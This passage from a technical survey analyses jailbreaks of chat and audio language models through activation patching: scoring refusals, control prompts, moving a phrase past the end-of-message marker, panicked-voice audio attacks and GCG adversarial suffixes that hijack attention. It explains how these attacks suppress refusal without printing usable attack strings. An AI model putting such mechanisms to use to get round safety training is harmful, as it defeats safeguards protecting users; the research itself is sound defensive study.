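The John and Mary task suggests a reason. On ordinary prompts, the copying heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping a name redirects this attention to the other name and otherwise leaves the mechanism intact, while noise splits it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the outputs of the steering heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half after noise (0.49). Under noise, a head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name appeared to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits the worry that noise breaks mechanisms as well as removing information.

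A jailbreak pair already includes a real failing prompt, so there is rarely a reason to add noise. Although unreadable adversarial suffixes are real inputs, they may raise the same concern as noise because they are unlike almost anything in the training data.

Probability was a poor score because it cannot fall below zero. Two heads in the John and Mary circuit make the right name less likely. After the swap, the right name's probability averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and a head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so it was missed. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both heads. Similarly, if a successful jailbreak has already reduced the probability of refusal to 1%, a component that makes refusal less likely can lower it by at most one more percentage point.

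The choice of score can reverse a component's apparent role. In a task where the model completes a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17"), head 6.1 looked harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability under noise corruption.

In some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues restored a window of several adjacent MLP layers together, which gives smoother and higher peaks. For comparison, Zhang and Nanda patched the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, joint patching gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum, respectively, and the single-layer results showed only a weak peak. Several layers may do something together that none does alone, or patching the whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In both cases, the result applies to the window as a whole rather than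 to the layer at its centre.

Zhang and Nanda recommend using prompts with replaced tokens, measuring effects by the logit difference, and patching single layers before trying windows of several layers. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, patched only in the denoising direction, and included no tasks that involved refusals, so applying their advice to jailbreaks is an extrapolation.

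Later work has mostly added to the list of choices that matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that tests of a proposed circuit are sensitive to six of them, including the direction of patching, the token positions and the value that replaces an activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) addresses the choice of replacement value by running its main experiments twice, first setting components to zero, a value with no special meaning for the model, and then to their average activation. This repetition takes little effort, and studies of attacks would benefit from it too.

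### Measuring a refusal

Refusal scores usually rely on the model's predictions for the first token of its reply, which seems reliable for some models. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and analysing dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. The logit difference between "I" and "Here" would separate harmful from harmless requests well.

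The word "I" can begin a refusal, but it can also begin "I can help with that". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows ten refusals token by token. In these, "sorry" came third, and the word that declines the request, such as "cannot", came seventh. A longer phrase is more specific but misses refusals with other wording. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as a score in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The phrase accounts for about 88% of the model's refusals, and the score has an AUROC of 0.764. This means that a random refused prompt scores higher than a random answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

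Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are a harder case. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rise to the top of the predictions in the last layers whether or not the model goes on to refuse, so a score that uses only the first token will not distinguish refusals from other responses.

The first token can mislead in ordinary chat models too. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park et al., 2026) tracked the balance between compliance words and refusal words at every step of 720 replies by four models to three kinds of attack. In 40% of the failed attacks, the balance favoured compliance before the first token, then shifted towards refusal as the model wrote. A first-token score would have counted these as compliance.

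KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, avoids the choice of words. It compares predictions for every possible first token, and the effect of a patch is

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{passing}} \,\|\, P_{\text{failing}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{passing}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

Zhang and Nanda consider KL divergence a reasonable metric for finding circuits. Its drawback for studying refusals is that it treats all differences between the two runs' output distributions alike, whether or not they affect refusal. Suppose the passing run begins with "I" and a patch changes the failing run's most likely first token from "Sure" to "Sorry". The model now refuses, but the divergence from the passing run may hardly have fallen, because "Sorry" is not "I" either. Like other metrics that use only the first token, KL divergence is also a poor measure of refusal in reasoning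 models, which reason before they answer.

A researcher can score a whole phrase by adding up the log-probability of each token given those before it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does this for numbers that span several tokens, and the same sum works for a standard refusal sentence. This score can reveal changes that don't appear in the model's reply. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared original prompts with rewritten versions in 658 cases where the reply to the rewritten prompt contained no detectable refusal. The average log-probability of a fixed refusal was still much higher on the rewritten prompts, at −8.4 compared with −24.5 on the originals, which made the refusal roughly ten million times more likely, though still very unlikely.

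Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can make a patch that damages the model look like one that restores the right answer. In an invented example, "Sure" has a log-probability of −0.1 in the failing run and "Sorry" has −6, for a refusal score of −5.9. The score in the passing run is +4. A patch then scrambles the model so that "Sure" falls to −5 while "Sorry" stays at −6. The score rises to −1, and the normalised effect is 4.9/9.9, or about 0.5. The patch appears to restore half the refusal, although "Sorry" is no more likely than before. Checking the two log-probabilities separately or reading a few replies would reveal this.

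Having a person or another model judge the full generated response comes closest to measuring what people care about. However, this is slow for a sweep of thousands of patches, and a yes-or-no label hides partial effects. If five heads each contribute a fifth of a refusal, patching any one of them may leave every label unchanged. Judges also make mistakes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) left one attack category out of its results because of a limitation in its evaluator.

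A judge also needs more than two labels. Chowdhury and colleagues count refusals, harmful answers and other replies separately, because a model that stops refusing may give a useless reply rather than a harmful one. None of these scores shows whether the model still recognises the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal without removing that recognition.

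Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores, since each takes little effort once the patched run exists, and trusting the logit difference most where the scores disagree. For jailbreaks, it is sensible to run the sweep with a continuous score and then judge full responses for the few components that stand out.

### Control prompts and the two-by-two design

Even when a pair scores well, the effect it reveals may not be specific to the attack. Rewriting a request as a scene from a play changes a model's internal states on any request, including a harmless one for a cake recipe. To separate this general effect from the effect on harmful requests, a researcher can apply the same edit to a harmful request and a harmless one, then compare the original and edited versions of both.

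Suppose that one head writes a refusal signal whose strength the researcher can measure, with these invented results:

| | Plain | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless request | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The edit lowers the signal by 4 points on harmful requests and by 1.5 on harmless ones, so only 2.5 points of the drop are specific to harmful requests. Comparing the columns gives the same figure, since the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks from 3 to 0.5. A study with only harmful prompts would have attributed all 4 points to the attack's effect on how the model handles harm.

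The 2.5 depends on the choice of scale. In proportional terms, the signal falls by almost the same amount on harmful requests (80%) as on harmless ones (75%). If the edit reduces the head's signal by about three-quarters on every request, subtraction will still give a positive number, because the signal started higher on harmful requests. Subtraction suits a head's direct contributions to the logits, because those contributions add up. For other measurements, both calculations are worth reporting.

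Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, applied the design to drug names. Language models tend to treat "dimicillin", an invented word with a real ending, as an antibiotic. For each of 653 real drugs, Mo and colleagues compared the real name (RR) with an invented stem plus the real ending (NR), the real stem plus an invented ending (RN), and a wholly invented word (NN). If $p$ is the probability of the answer under study, the part that depends on having the right stem and ending together is

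$$p_{RR} - p_{NR} - p_{RN} + p_{NN}$$

The combined term, which is the effect of a name's parts together minus the sum of their separate effects, can be negative. For the antihistamine antazoline, the real ending alone had 2.27 times the effect of the full name in one model, and the combined term was −1.52 times the full name's effect. A single pair contrasting the real name with an invented word would have shown only the total effect.

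The four versions also make patching more precise. Mo and colleagues patched activations from the other three versions into the prompt with the wholly invented name. States from the version with the real ending had strong effects at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. States from the version with the real stem had much weaker effects. Comparing the source prompts thus showed which part of the name the patched states carried.

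For jailbreaks, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a benign counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and ran both with and without the wrapper. They subtract the average benign state from the average harmful one to get a contrast $r$ for plain requests and $\delta$ for wrapped ones, and then calculate how much of the original contrast survives:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\|r\|^2}$$

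(They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) With the single-number signal in the table, $r$ is 3 and $\delta$ is 0.5, so $\rho$ is 1.5/9, or about 0.17. The design depends on good counterparts. Turning a harmful request into a benign one changes its wording as well as its purpose, so some of the contrast may come from the wording. As a similar control, Park and colleagues measure each attack against harmless requests in the same attack format.

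Harmless requests do not control for the size of an edit. Garg and Beck's probes distinguished damaged inputs from intact ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers (AUROC 0.96 to 1.00), even though the models often still answered the damaged inputs correctly. Comparing only failed inputs with intact ones would therefore turn up many differences that reflect the damage, not the failure. Garg and Beck instead compared failed inputs with equally damaged ones from which the model had recovered. In their 10-layer model, the final-position states of recovered inputs kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to those of intact inputs (1 means the same direction), while the similarity for failed inputs fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. In the chat models, this measure often failed to separate the two groups.

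The comparison also suggests that attribution patching, which uses a linear estimate, may be least reliable on the failed inputs that a study of failures needs to explain. By the final layer, the estimate's error at the full distance between intact and damaged states was around six to eight times as large for failed inputs as for recovered ones.

Jailbreak experiments often produce this control without extra work, because the same wrapper usually stops the model from refusing some requests but not others. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse these two groups separately. The groups contain different requests, though, so a better control would keep the request the same and change the wrapper slightly until it stopped working.

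The remaining control, a patch from an unrelated prompt, depends on which prompt the researcher picks. A harmless prompt tests only for general damage to the model. An unrelated request that the model refused can also test how general the head's signal is. If the head's output on that request restores the refusal as well as its output on the plain request does, the head probably carries a general signal to refuse and nothing particular to the request in the pair. Chowdhury and colleagues also check their selection of components by comparing the chosen heads with random groups containing the same number of heads from each layer.

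## What changes inside a chat model when the same words are placed or spoken differently?

Some jailbreaks keep the wording of a prompt and change only where a phrase appears or how a speaker says it. Because both prompts in such a pair use the same words, the model can't be reacting to new ones, which remains a possible explanation for most other jailbreak pairs. These pairs still change more than one thing at a time. Moving a phrase changes which token comes last, and a panicked voice is both faster and more variable in pitch than a neutral one.

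### Moving a phrase across the end of the user's message

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a jailbreak that only moves a short phrase. Both prompts contain the same harmful request and the same phrase, which invites the model to carry on with an answer. In the passing prompt, the phrase ends the user's message. In the failing prompt, it comes after the marker that closes the message, so it reads as the start of the model's own reply.

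The researchers tested the chat models LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three collections of harmful requests. Both models complied much more often after the move, though on LLaMA-2 the attack succeeded for only 16% of requests in AdvBench and 26% in JailbreakBench, compared with 58% in MaliciousInstruct. The researchers cut off replies after 32 tokens and used GPT-4 to judge them, so a reply that starts to comply and later turns into a refusal could count as a success.

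The request comes first in both prompts, so the model's states on it are identical in the two runs. In the failing prompt, the closing marker directly follows the request, as it would if the phrase were absent. The failing run therefore contains the same states from which the model would begin its reply to the plain request, usually with a refusal.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) makes the same point about a closely related attack, which forces the reply to open with a few agreeable words. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%, although the model processed the prompt exactly as before. The failure must therefore begin on the tokens after the marker. Any information about the request that the model has computed by then remains available to later tokens.

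### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng and colleagues used path patching to look for the attention heads involved, averaging the results over 100 samples. Most heads in LLaMA-2 had little effect, and the strongest effects clustered in layers 15–17 and 25–27 of the model's 32. The researchers then switched off the ten highest-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero. They called a head a safety head if switching it off raised the jailbreak's success rate, and a continuation head if doing so lowered the rate. Head 27.7, for example, is a safety head, and 13.17, which lies outside both clusters, is a continuation head.

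They also tried the opposite of switching heads off, which was to multiply a head's output by up to five. These are the attack success rates in LLaMA-2, in per cent, for groups of three heads:

| | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads off | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
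| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Random heads off | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |

Amplifying one continuation head raised the success rate on AdvBench to 53.9%. Amplifying more heads did not always have a larger effect. On JailbreakBench, amplifying two safety heads lowered the rate to 14%, slightly lower than with three. In Qwen2.5 too, amplifying safety heads lowered the success rate on all three collections, and amplifying continuation heads raised it.

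The row for random heads, averaged over three groups, shows that switching off three heads chosen at random is not enough to change the outcome. The table has no such comparison for amplification, which is a much more drastic change. This gap matters more for the safety heads, because a model damaged by amplification would probably write fewer usable harmful answers, and that could account for part of the fall to 4.4%. Damage is very unlikely to explain the rise to 64% with the continuation heads.

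The two rows with safety or continuation heads switched off provide less independent support than they seem to, because Deng and colleagues had used this same test to sort the heads. The effect sizes are still informative. With all three continuation heads off, the attack kept 70% of its success rate on AdvBench and about three-quarters on the other two collections, so either other heads took over or most of the attack did not depend on these three.

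Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises primarily from a competition between the model's tendency to continue a text and its safety training, and they base a steering method and a distilled model on this idea. Their amplification results show that a few heads can push the outcome either way when run at five times their normal strength. In the actual attack, however, the heads run at normal strength, and the measured contribution of the continuation heads is modest.

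### A mismatch in the patching formula

The paper describes its patching as noising, which means copying one head's activation from the jailbroken run into the refusing run. The score, $\Delta$, is the jailbroken run's KL divergence from the refusing run minus the patched run's divergence from the refusing run. The paper interprets a large positive value as a sign that the patch has restored the refusal. This can't be right for the procedure described, because the refusing run already refuses. If the copied activation has no effect, the patched run is identical to the refusing run, so its divergence is zero and $\Delta$ takes its largest possible value. $\Delta$ falls as a head pushes the model further from its refusal, so choosing the heads with the highest scores would select those that have no effect.

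The formula works as the paper reads it if the copying goes the other way, from the refusing run into the jailbroken one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the divergence between the two unmodified runs is 5:

| Effect of the head | Noising, as described | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Partial | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Complete | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

The reported results look like they came from denoising. Deng and colleagues found small values for most heads, whereas noising would have put most heads near the maximum. In another version of the paper, the heat map's colours represent increases and decreases in divergence. Noising cannot produce a decrease, since the refusing run starts with zero divergence from itself. Switching off the selected heads also had a much larger effect than switching off random ones, which would be strange if the ranking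 had put heads with no effect at the top.

Judging from the pattern of results, the description of the direction is probably a mistake, and the ranking probably stands. The appendix doesn't settle the direction, and the promised code isn't included with the paper. The direction affects how to interpret the heads, because denoising would show which changes the attack needed, while noising would show which changes were enough to weaken the refusal.

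Another feature of the search makes the scores hard to interpret. The paper says it kept all other components as they were in the original run. If that is literally true, the scores measure only what a head adds directly to the logits and miss its influence through later heads.

The other difficulty is that the model is about to begin a reply in the passing run but is in the middle of one in the failing run. The most likely next words would differ between those two positions even if the request were for a cake recipe, and KL divergence counts every such difference. Some of the high-scoring heads may be responding only to whether a reply has started. Repeating the patching with harmless requests, keeping the same phrase in the same two places, would show how many.

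### Recognising harm and refusing

To find out what the safety heads do, Deng and colleagues also adapted a test from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that distinguishes detecting harm from refusing. The model must judge whether a request is harmful and can answer only "Yes" or "No". For a harmful request, the correct answer is "Yes", but a tendency to refuse would favour "No". Amplifying heads that detect harm should therefore produce more "Yes" answers, while amplifying heads that carry out refusals should produce more "No" answers.

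Amplifying the safety heads had opposite effects in the two models. Unmodified LLaMA-2 classified 89.0% of the harmful AdvBench requests as harmful. Switching off its safety heads lowered this rate to 51.5%, and amplifying them to five times their normal strength raised it to 96.2%. In Qwen2.5, switching off the safety heads left the rate at 97.1%, while amplifying them lowered it to 92.9% at three times their normal strength, 57.1% at four times and 44.6% at five times. Deng and colleagues conclude that the safety heads mainly recognise harm in LLaMA-2 and mainly carry out refusals in Qwen2.5.

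The LLaMA-2 result is more convincing. Removing the heads had a large effect without any amplification, and the share of "Yes" answers on harmless instructions never rose above 2%, so the heads were not simply pushing the model towards "Yes". In Qwen2.5, the heads had little effect until they were amplified to four times their normal strength. Either excessive refusal or a broken model would explain the effect at that strength. The perfect score on harmless instructions cannot distinguish the two, because "No" is the right answer there. Amplifying random heads by the same factor would help tell them apart.

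The LLaMA-2 result comes from asking the model directly about the request, without the jailbreak, so it does not mean that the jailbreak works by stopping the model from recognising harm. In the jailbreak, the states on the request and at the closing marker are the same as for the plain request.

### The same attack on models without safety training

If the jailbreak is a competition, it should be possible to observe each side separately. Kwon isolated one side by using base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. Kwon then used an attention knockout to stop the first tokens of the model's reply from attending to the forced opening.

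In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention to the opening raised refusals from 3% to 24% and lowered the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave 1% and 50%, so the effect was specific to the opening. When Kwon ran the same knockout on the base version, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control again had no effect (64%). In a base model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control.

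The base models have no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, so its effect on them must come from ordinary text continuation. Kwon argues that continuation also explains most of the opening's effect on the chat models. Safety training mainly determines what the model does once that effect weakens. When the knockout reduced the probability of compliance, 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with only 3% in the base model.

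This fits half of Deng and colleagues' account, since their continuation heads may well continue any text, harmful or not. Their idea of two evenly matched forces fits less well, because the part specific to safety training was small in Kwon's experiments. The comparison is loose, since Kwon mostly used a much smaller model and looked at routes between tokens instead of individual heads. Amplifying the same continuation heads in the base version of LLaMA-2 would be a more direct check. If harmful continuations became more common there too, the heads would have little to do with safety training.

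### The same sentence in a panicked voice

An audio language model turns a recording into vectors and passes them to a language model of the kind discussed so far. Researchers can therefore keep every word of a request and change only how it sounds. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, used speech software to read harmful requests in a neutral voice and five other ways. They adjusted all recordings to the same loudness and dropped requests whose recordings did not match the transcript closely enough.

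On Qwen2-Audio, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the neutral recordings led to harmful answers for 4 of the 95 remaining requests. The panicked recordings, made with the same synthetic speaker, led to harmful answers for 38. When three people each recorded 20 requests in a panicked voice, the rate was similar, with harmful answers to 25 of the 60.

Almost any departure from neutral speech seems to help an attack succeed, which makes it less clear that the model responds to distress in particular. An angry voice succeeded on 35 requests, fast speech on 32, a commanding voice on 29, and whispering on 28, though the commanding voice required a different speaker. The fast recordings had almost the same variation in pitch as the neutral ones, and the whispered recordings were slower than neutral. Qian and Li suggest that emotionally intense speech may have been rare in safety training.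 A broader version of that explanation, that unusual speech of any kind was rare, would fit all five deliveries.

### How the audio study chose layer 14, head 11

For the internal analysis, Qian and Li used a separate set of 200 examples. They first compared the activations in layer 14 with a "refusal centroid", a reference point for refusal in activation space. When the delivery was emotional, cosine similarity to this point fell from 0.92 to 0.65.

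To narrow this down, they scored all 784 attention heads that they list for the model's decoder. On 60% of the data, they trained a probe for each head to tell harmful activations from refusal-like ones, and recorded its AUROC. They also measured how far the head's similarity to the refusal centroid shifted between neutral and panicked recordings. The score is the product of the two:

$$I = \text{AUROC} \times |\Delta_{\text{refusal}}|$$

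Head 11 in layer 14 had the highest score, about 0.22, from an AUROC of 0.81 and a shift of 0.27.

This formula gives the probe less weight than it appears to, so the ranking depends mostly on how much a head's activations change with the voice. Guessing yields an AUROC of 0.5, not 0, so a head with no information about refusal still gets half of its possible score. A head at chance level with a shift of 0.5 would score 0.25, higher than the top-ranked head.

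Neither number measures whether the head affects the answer, and good separation doesn't guarantee an effect. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5-Omni, another audio model, that separated harmful from harmless spoken requests almost perfectly at both layer 8 and layer 16 (AUROC of at least 0.997). They then removed the direction at one layer at a time and measured a refusal score based on the logits for the first token of the reply. The score fell by 7.10 at layer 16 but only 0.10 at layer 8, although a probe would have rated the two layers as equally good candidates.

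The effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79 when Foo and Lee replaced their template-based harmless comparison requests with more natural ones, but it remained far larger than at layer 8 (0.03). Their method may understate the role of early layers, because later layers can sometimes make up for what one layer has lost. The study did not vary the emotional delivery of the speech, so its results apply to the practice of choosing a component by how well a probe can read it, but not to panic itself.

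### The test on held-out recordings

Qian and Li went beyond the probe and patched the head's activations on the remaining 40% of the data, which they had not used to select the head. Restoring what they call benign activations made harmful answers less frequent. Random patches changed the model's behaviour little, and moving the activations halfway had an intermediate effect.

Keeping the test data separate was important because the best of 784 heads will look good on the data used to select it, even if its lead is partly luck. The random patches control for general disturbance. The paper describes all three outcomes without giving numbers, so the size of the effects is unclear. Its description would fit a drop in harmful answers from 40% to 38% as well as one from 40% to 5%.

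It would also help to know where the benign activations came from. A patch from the neutral recording of the same request isolates the effect of the voice, while a patch from harmless requests changes the content too. In Kwon's experiments, replacing the state at the start of the reply with an average from harmful prompts restored refusals in 100% of cases, but so did an average from harmless prompts. The inserted state had interrupted the reply, and the model had defaulted to refusing. Random patches may miss this kind of effect, so a patch from an unrelated real recording would be a better control.

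The recordings are also hard to align. The panicked speech ran at 185 words per minute and the neutral speech at 150, so the panicked version of a request is about a fifth shorter. Copying activations by position would then often pair different words, even though the transcript is the same.

Qian and Li describe the head only as a "candidate locus" associated with refusal. They patched one head in one model, which cannot show that this head is special. Patching the next few heads in the ranking would be an obvious comparison. They also leave open whether refusal weakens because the speech is unfamiliar, because attention shifts, or because the model reacts to a distressed caller as a crisis responder would. Patching one head could reduce harmful answers under any of these explanations.

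It is also uncertain whether the location would matter in other audio models. Foo and Lee removed their refusal direction in four models and saw similar drops in the refusal score, between about 5.6 and 7.7. But the removal turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox, and none in DeSTA2.5.

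## How does an adversarial suffix take effect?

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually unreadable, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to get a chat model to answer it. The suffix adds tokens but leaves the request itself unchanged, so a researcher can keep the request fixed and replace a suffix that works with one that doesn't. Much of this research uses suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for them automatically.

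The suffix is part of the user's message, so it comes before the template tokens that open the model's reply. It can change the states at all the template tokens that follow it, including the last one, from which the model computes the first token of its reply. In the attack that moved a phrase past the closing marker, by contrast, the state at that marker was the same as for the plain request.

### What to compare a working suffix with

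Comparing a request with and without a working suffix mixes the effect of that suffix with the effect of appending any text. Any added string moves the request further from the reply and gives the template tokens more text to attend to. Arditi and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They used one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small chat model, and 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with the working suffix, and with a new random string of the same length.

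They measured the strength of the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that largely determines whether the model refuses. The working suffix weakened it so much that the harmful requests looked like harmless ones on this measure. This result comes from one model and one suffix, and it doesn't show how the suffix weakens the refusal direction.

A random string may differ from an optimised suffix in ways other than whether the attack works. The search might produce certain kinds of token more often, which would affect the model's internal states even when the attack fails. A suffix from the same search that failed on the same request is a closer match, but finding enough of these requires a large set of suffixes.

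Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful instructions, which allow 889,200 combinations. The same instruction can therefore appear with suffixes that succeed and suffixes that fail. Matching on the instruction is important because some instructions are easier to jailbreak than others. Without it, the successful attacks would include more of the easy instructions, and differences between instructions could be mistaken for effects of the suffix. The main model was Gemma2-2B-it, a chat model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and the paper checked its findings on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

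Two suffixes may share few tokens, so these pairs are not minimal in wording. As with roleplay wrappers, it is better to patch at the template tokens than at the added text.

### The route to the template tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif used attention knockout on about 1,000 successful attacks to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix. This largely stopped the attacks from working, so the attacks depended on that attention.

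Knockout can't show whether the route is enough for the attack to succeed, because every token of the reply can also attend to the suffix directly, and the attack might need that influence as well. To test this, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same instruction, but one had a suffix that had succeeded and the other had a suffix that had failed. The researchers copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the unsuccessful one. In most pairs the model then complied, although the prompt still contained the unsuccessful suffix.

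The knockout is a test of necessity because it starts from a working attack and takes one thing away. The patching is a test of sufficiency because it starts from a refusal and adds one thing from a working attack. Both terms refer here to the jailbreak and not to the refusal. (The successful attack is the failing run, so this patching is noising.)

Success in a patching test doesn't imply success in a blocking test, or the reverse. If a suffix could cause compliance through either of two routes, patching one would cause compliance, but blocking it would not stop the attack. If the suffix needed both routes, blocking either would stop the attack, but patching only one would not cause compliance.

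Part of both results follows from how a chat model is built. The suffix can't alter the states at the request tokens, so it can influence the first token of the reply only through the template tokens. If the knockout covers every layer, the states at the template tokens will differ from those for the plain request only by small effects of the greater distance between tokens, so the model should begin with its usual refusal. Similarly, copying the attention outputs at every template token and every layer must reproduce the first token of the successful attack.

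Most of the suffix's effect seems to be in place by the time the reply begins. Under the knockout, reply tokens after the first could attend to the suffix, but the attacks still failed. In the patched runs, those later tokens could attend only to a suffix that had failed, yet the model usually complied. Kwon's experiments suggest why this early effect could be enough, since forcing a small chat model to begin its reply with a few agreeable words nearly eliminated refusals.

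### Measuring how far the suffix dominates

A template token attends to many other tokens, so Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif also measured how much of its attention output comes from the suffix. The attention output at a token is a sum of contributions from all the tokens it attends to. If $y$ is the total and $y_S$ is the part contributed by the suffix, the dominance score is

$$D = \frac{\langle y_S, y \rangle}{\|y\|^2}$$

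The numerator is large when the suffix's part is long and points in the same direction as the total. Dividing it by the squared length of the total gives the suffix's share of the total.

Take a total of (3, 1) and a suffix part of (2.4, 0.6), both invented. The score is

$$D = \frac{2.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1}{3^2 + 1^2} = \frac{7.8}{10} = 0.78$$

The rest of the prompt contributes (0.6, 0.4), which gives it a share of 0.22. The shares add up to 1, but one share can exceed 1 when another part contributes in the opposite direction. If the suffix contributed (4, 1) and the rest of the prompt (−1, 0), their shares would be 1.3 and −0.3.

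The score is more informative than an attention weight because it accounts for what the heads copy as well as how strongly they attend. A head can give a token a large weight but copy almost nothing from it.

A suffix with a high score can make the model more likely to refuse rather than comply. For example, if the second number in each of the first pair of vectors measured the tendency to refuse, the suffix, with a dominance of 0.78, would contribute 0.6 to refusal and the rest of the prompt 0.4. We can draw conclusions about safety from the score only if we combine it with patching or with a measurement of the refusal direction.

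A suffix's position right next to the template tokens contributes to its dominance but can't fully explain it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif compared six kinds of suffix and found that those from GCG had unusually high scores. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that when the adversarial string came first, attention at most layers of a Llama model stayed mainly on the request, even in successful attacks.

GCG suffixes also vary in how many requests they work on, which the researchers call universality. More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance scores, with a correlation of 0.55 in Gemma and 0.62 in Qwen. Squaring these figures suggests that dominance accounts for about 30% and 38% of the variation in universality. That is a lot for a measure that ignores whether the suffix pushes towards refusal or away from it, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The correlation doesn't establish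 that dominance makes a suffix universal, because a successful search might produce suffixes that are both more dominant and better in some other way.

### Weakening the suffix's influence

An intervention can provide better evidence than a correlation. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif built a mitigation that weakens unusually dominant attention contributions while the model processes a prompt. It at least halved the attack success rate, with what they describe as a minimal loss of utility. They mention reductions of up to tenfold, but the largest in their results is about sixfold. The relative reduction is more useful than the success rate before mitigation, about 60%, which depends on the mix of prompts they chose for the test and is a poor estimate of how often such attacks work in general.

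The mitigation lowers utility only slightly, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the reduction in attack success, though tests on ordinary tasks may miss some of the damage. People often put their most important instruction last, such as "answer in French" after a long document, and that instruction may need to dominate the attention output for the model to follow it. Testing such prompts would show whether the mitigation also weakens legitimate instructions.

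### From attention to refusal

A suffix could act through attention by contributing content that pushes the model towards compliance, or by drawing attention away from the request. Attention weights add up to one, so any attention the suffix gains comes from other tokens. If a head gives the request a weight of 0.6, and the suffix then takes half of the head's total attention, reducing the other tokens' weights proportionally, the request's weight falls to 0.3. The head then copies half as much of any sign of harm in the request.

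Patching the whole attention output cannot separate these effects, because the output reflects both what the suffix adds and what the request loses. The dominance score helps only a little. A suffix that attracted attention and contributed nothing would score zero, but a high score could still reflect both effects.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* offers evidence that the suffix does more than draw attention away from the request. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionate attention from later tokens, as punctuation marks and template tokens often do. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tended to become sinks. Reducing the influence of these sinks lowered attack success by up to 84%, and increasing it raised attack success. The sinks' contributions changed the residual stream along the refusal direction, weakening refusal cumulatively across the layers. Lost attention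 to the request could still account for some of the effect. Keeping the attention weights of a successful attack while removing what the heads copy from the suffix would isolate that part. If the model still complied, drawing attention away from the request would be enough to make the attack work.

Adversarial suffixes also affect safety-related directions other than refusal. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used a form of contrastive pair to build directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing one concept and 1,000 expressing the other, and each story shared its set-up with a story in the opposite set. The direction is the difference between the average activations on the two sets. The researchers compared activations at the last template token with and without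 a GCG suffix, and found shifts along safety-related directions. Steering the model against these shifts reduced harmful outputs without causing more refusals of benign requests.

Steering alone is weak evidence about the cause, because pushing a model towards caution might reduce harmful answers under any jailbreak. The result on benign requests rules out the simplest version of that objection, that the steered model refuses everything. Testing a random suffix of the same length would show how much of the shift comes from appending any string.

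### A different account from safety classifiers

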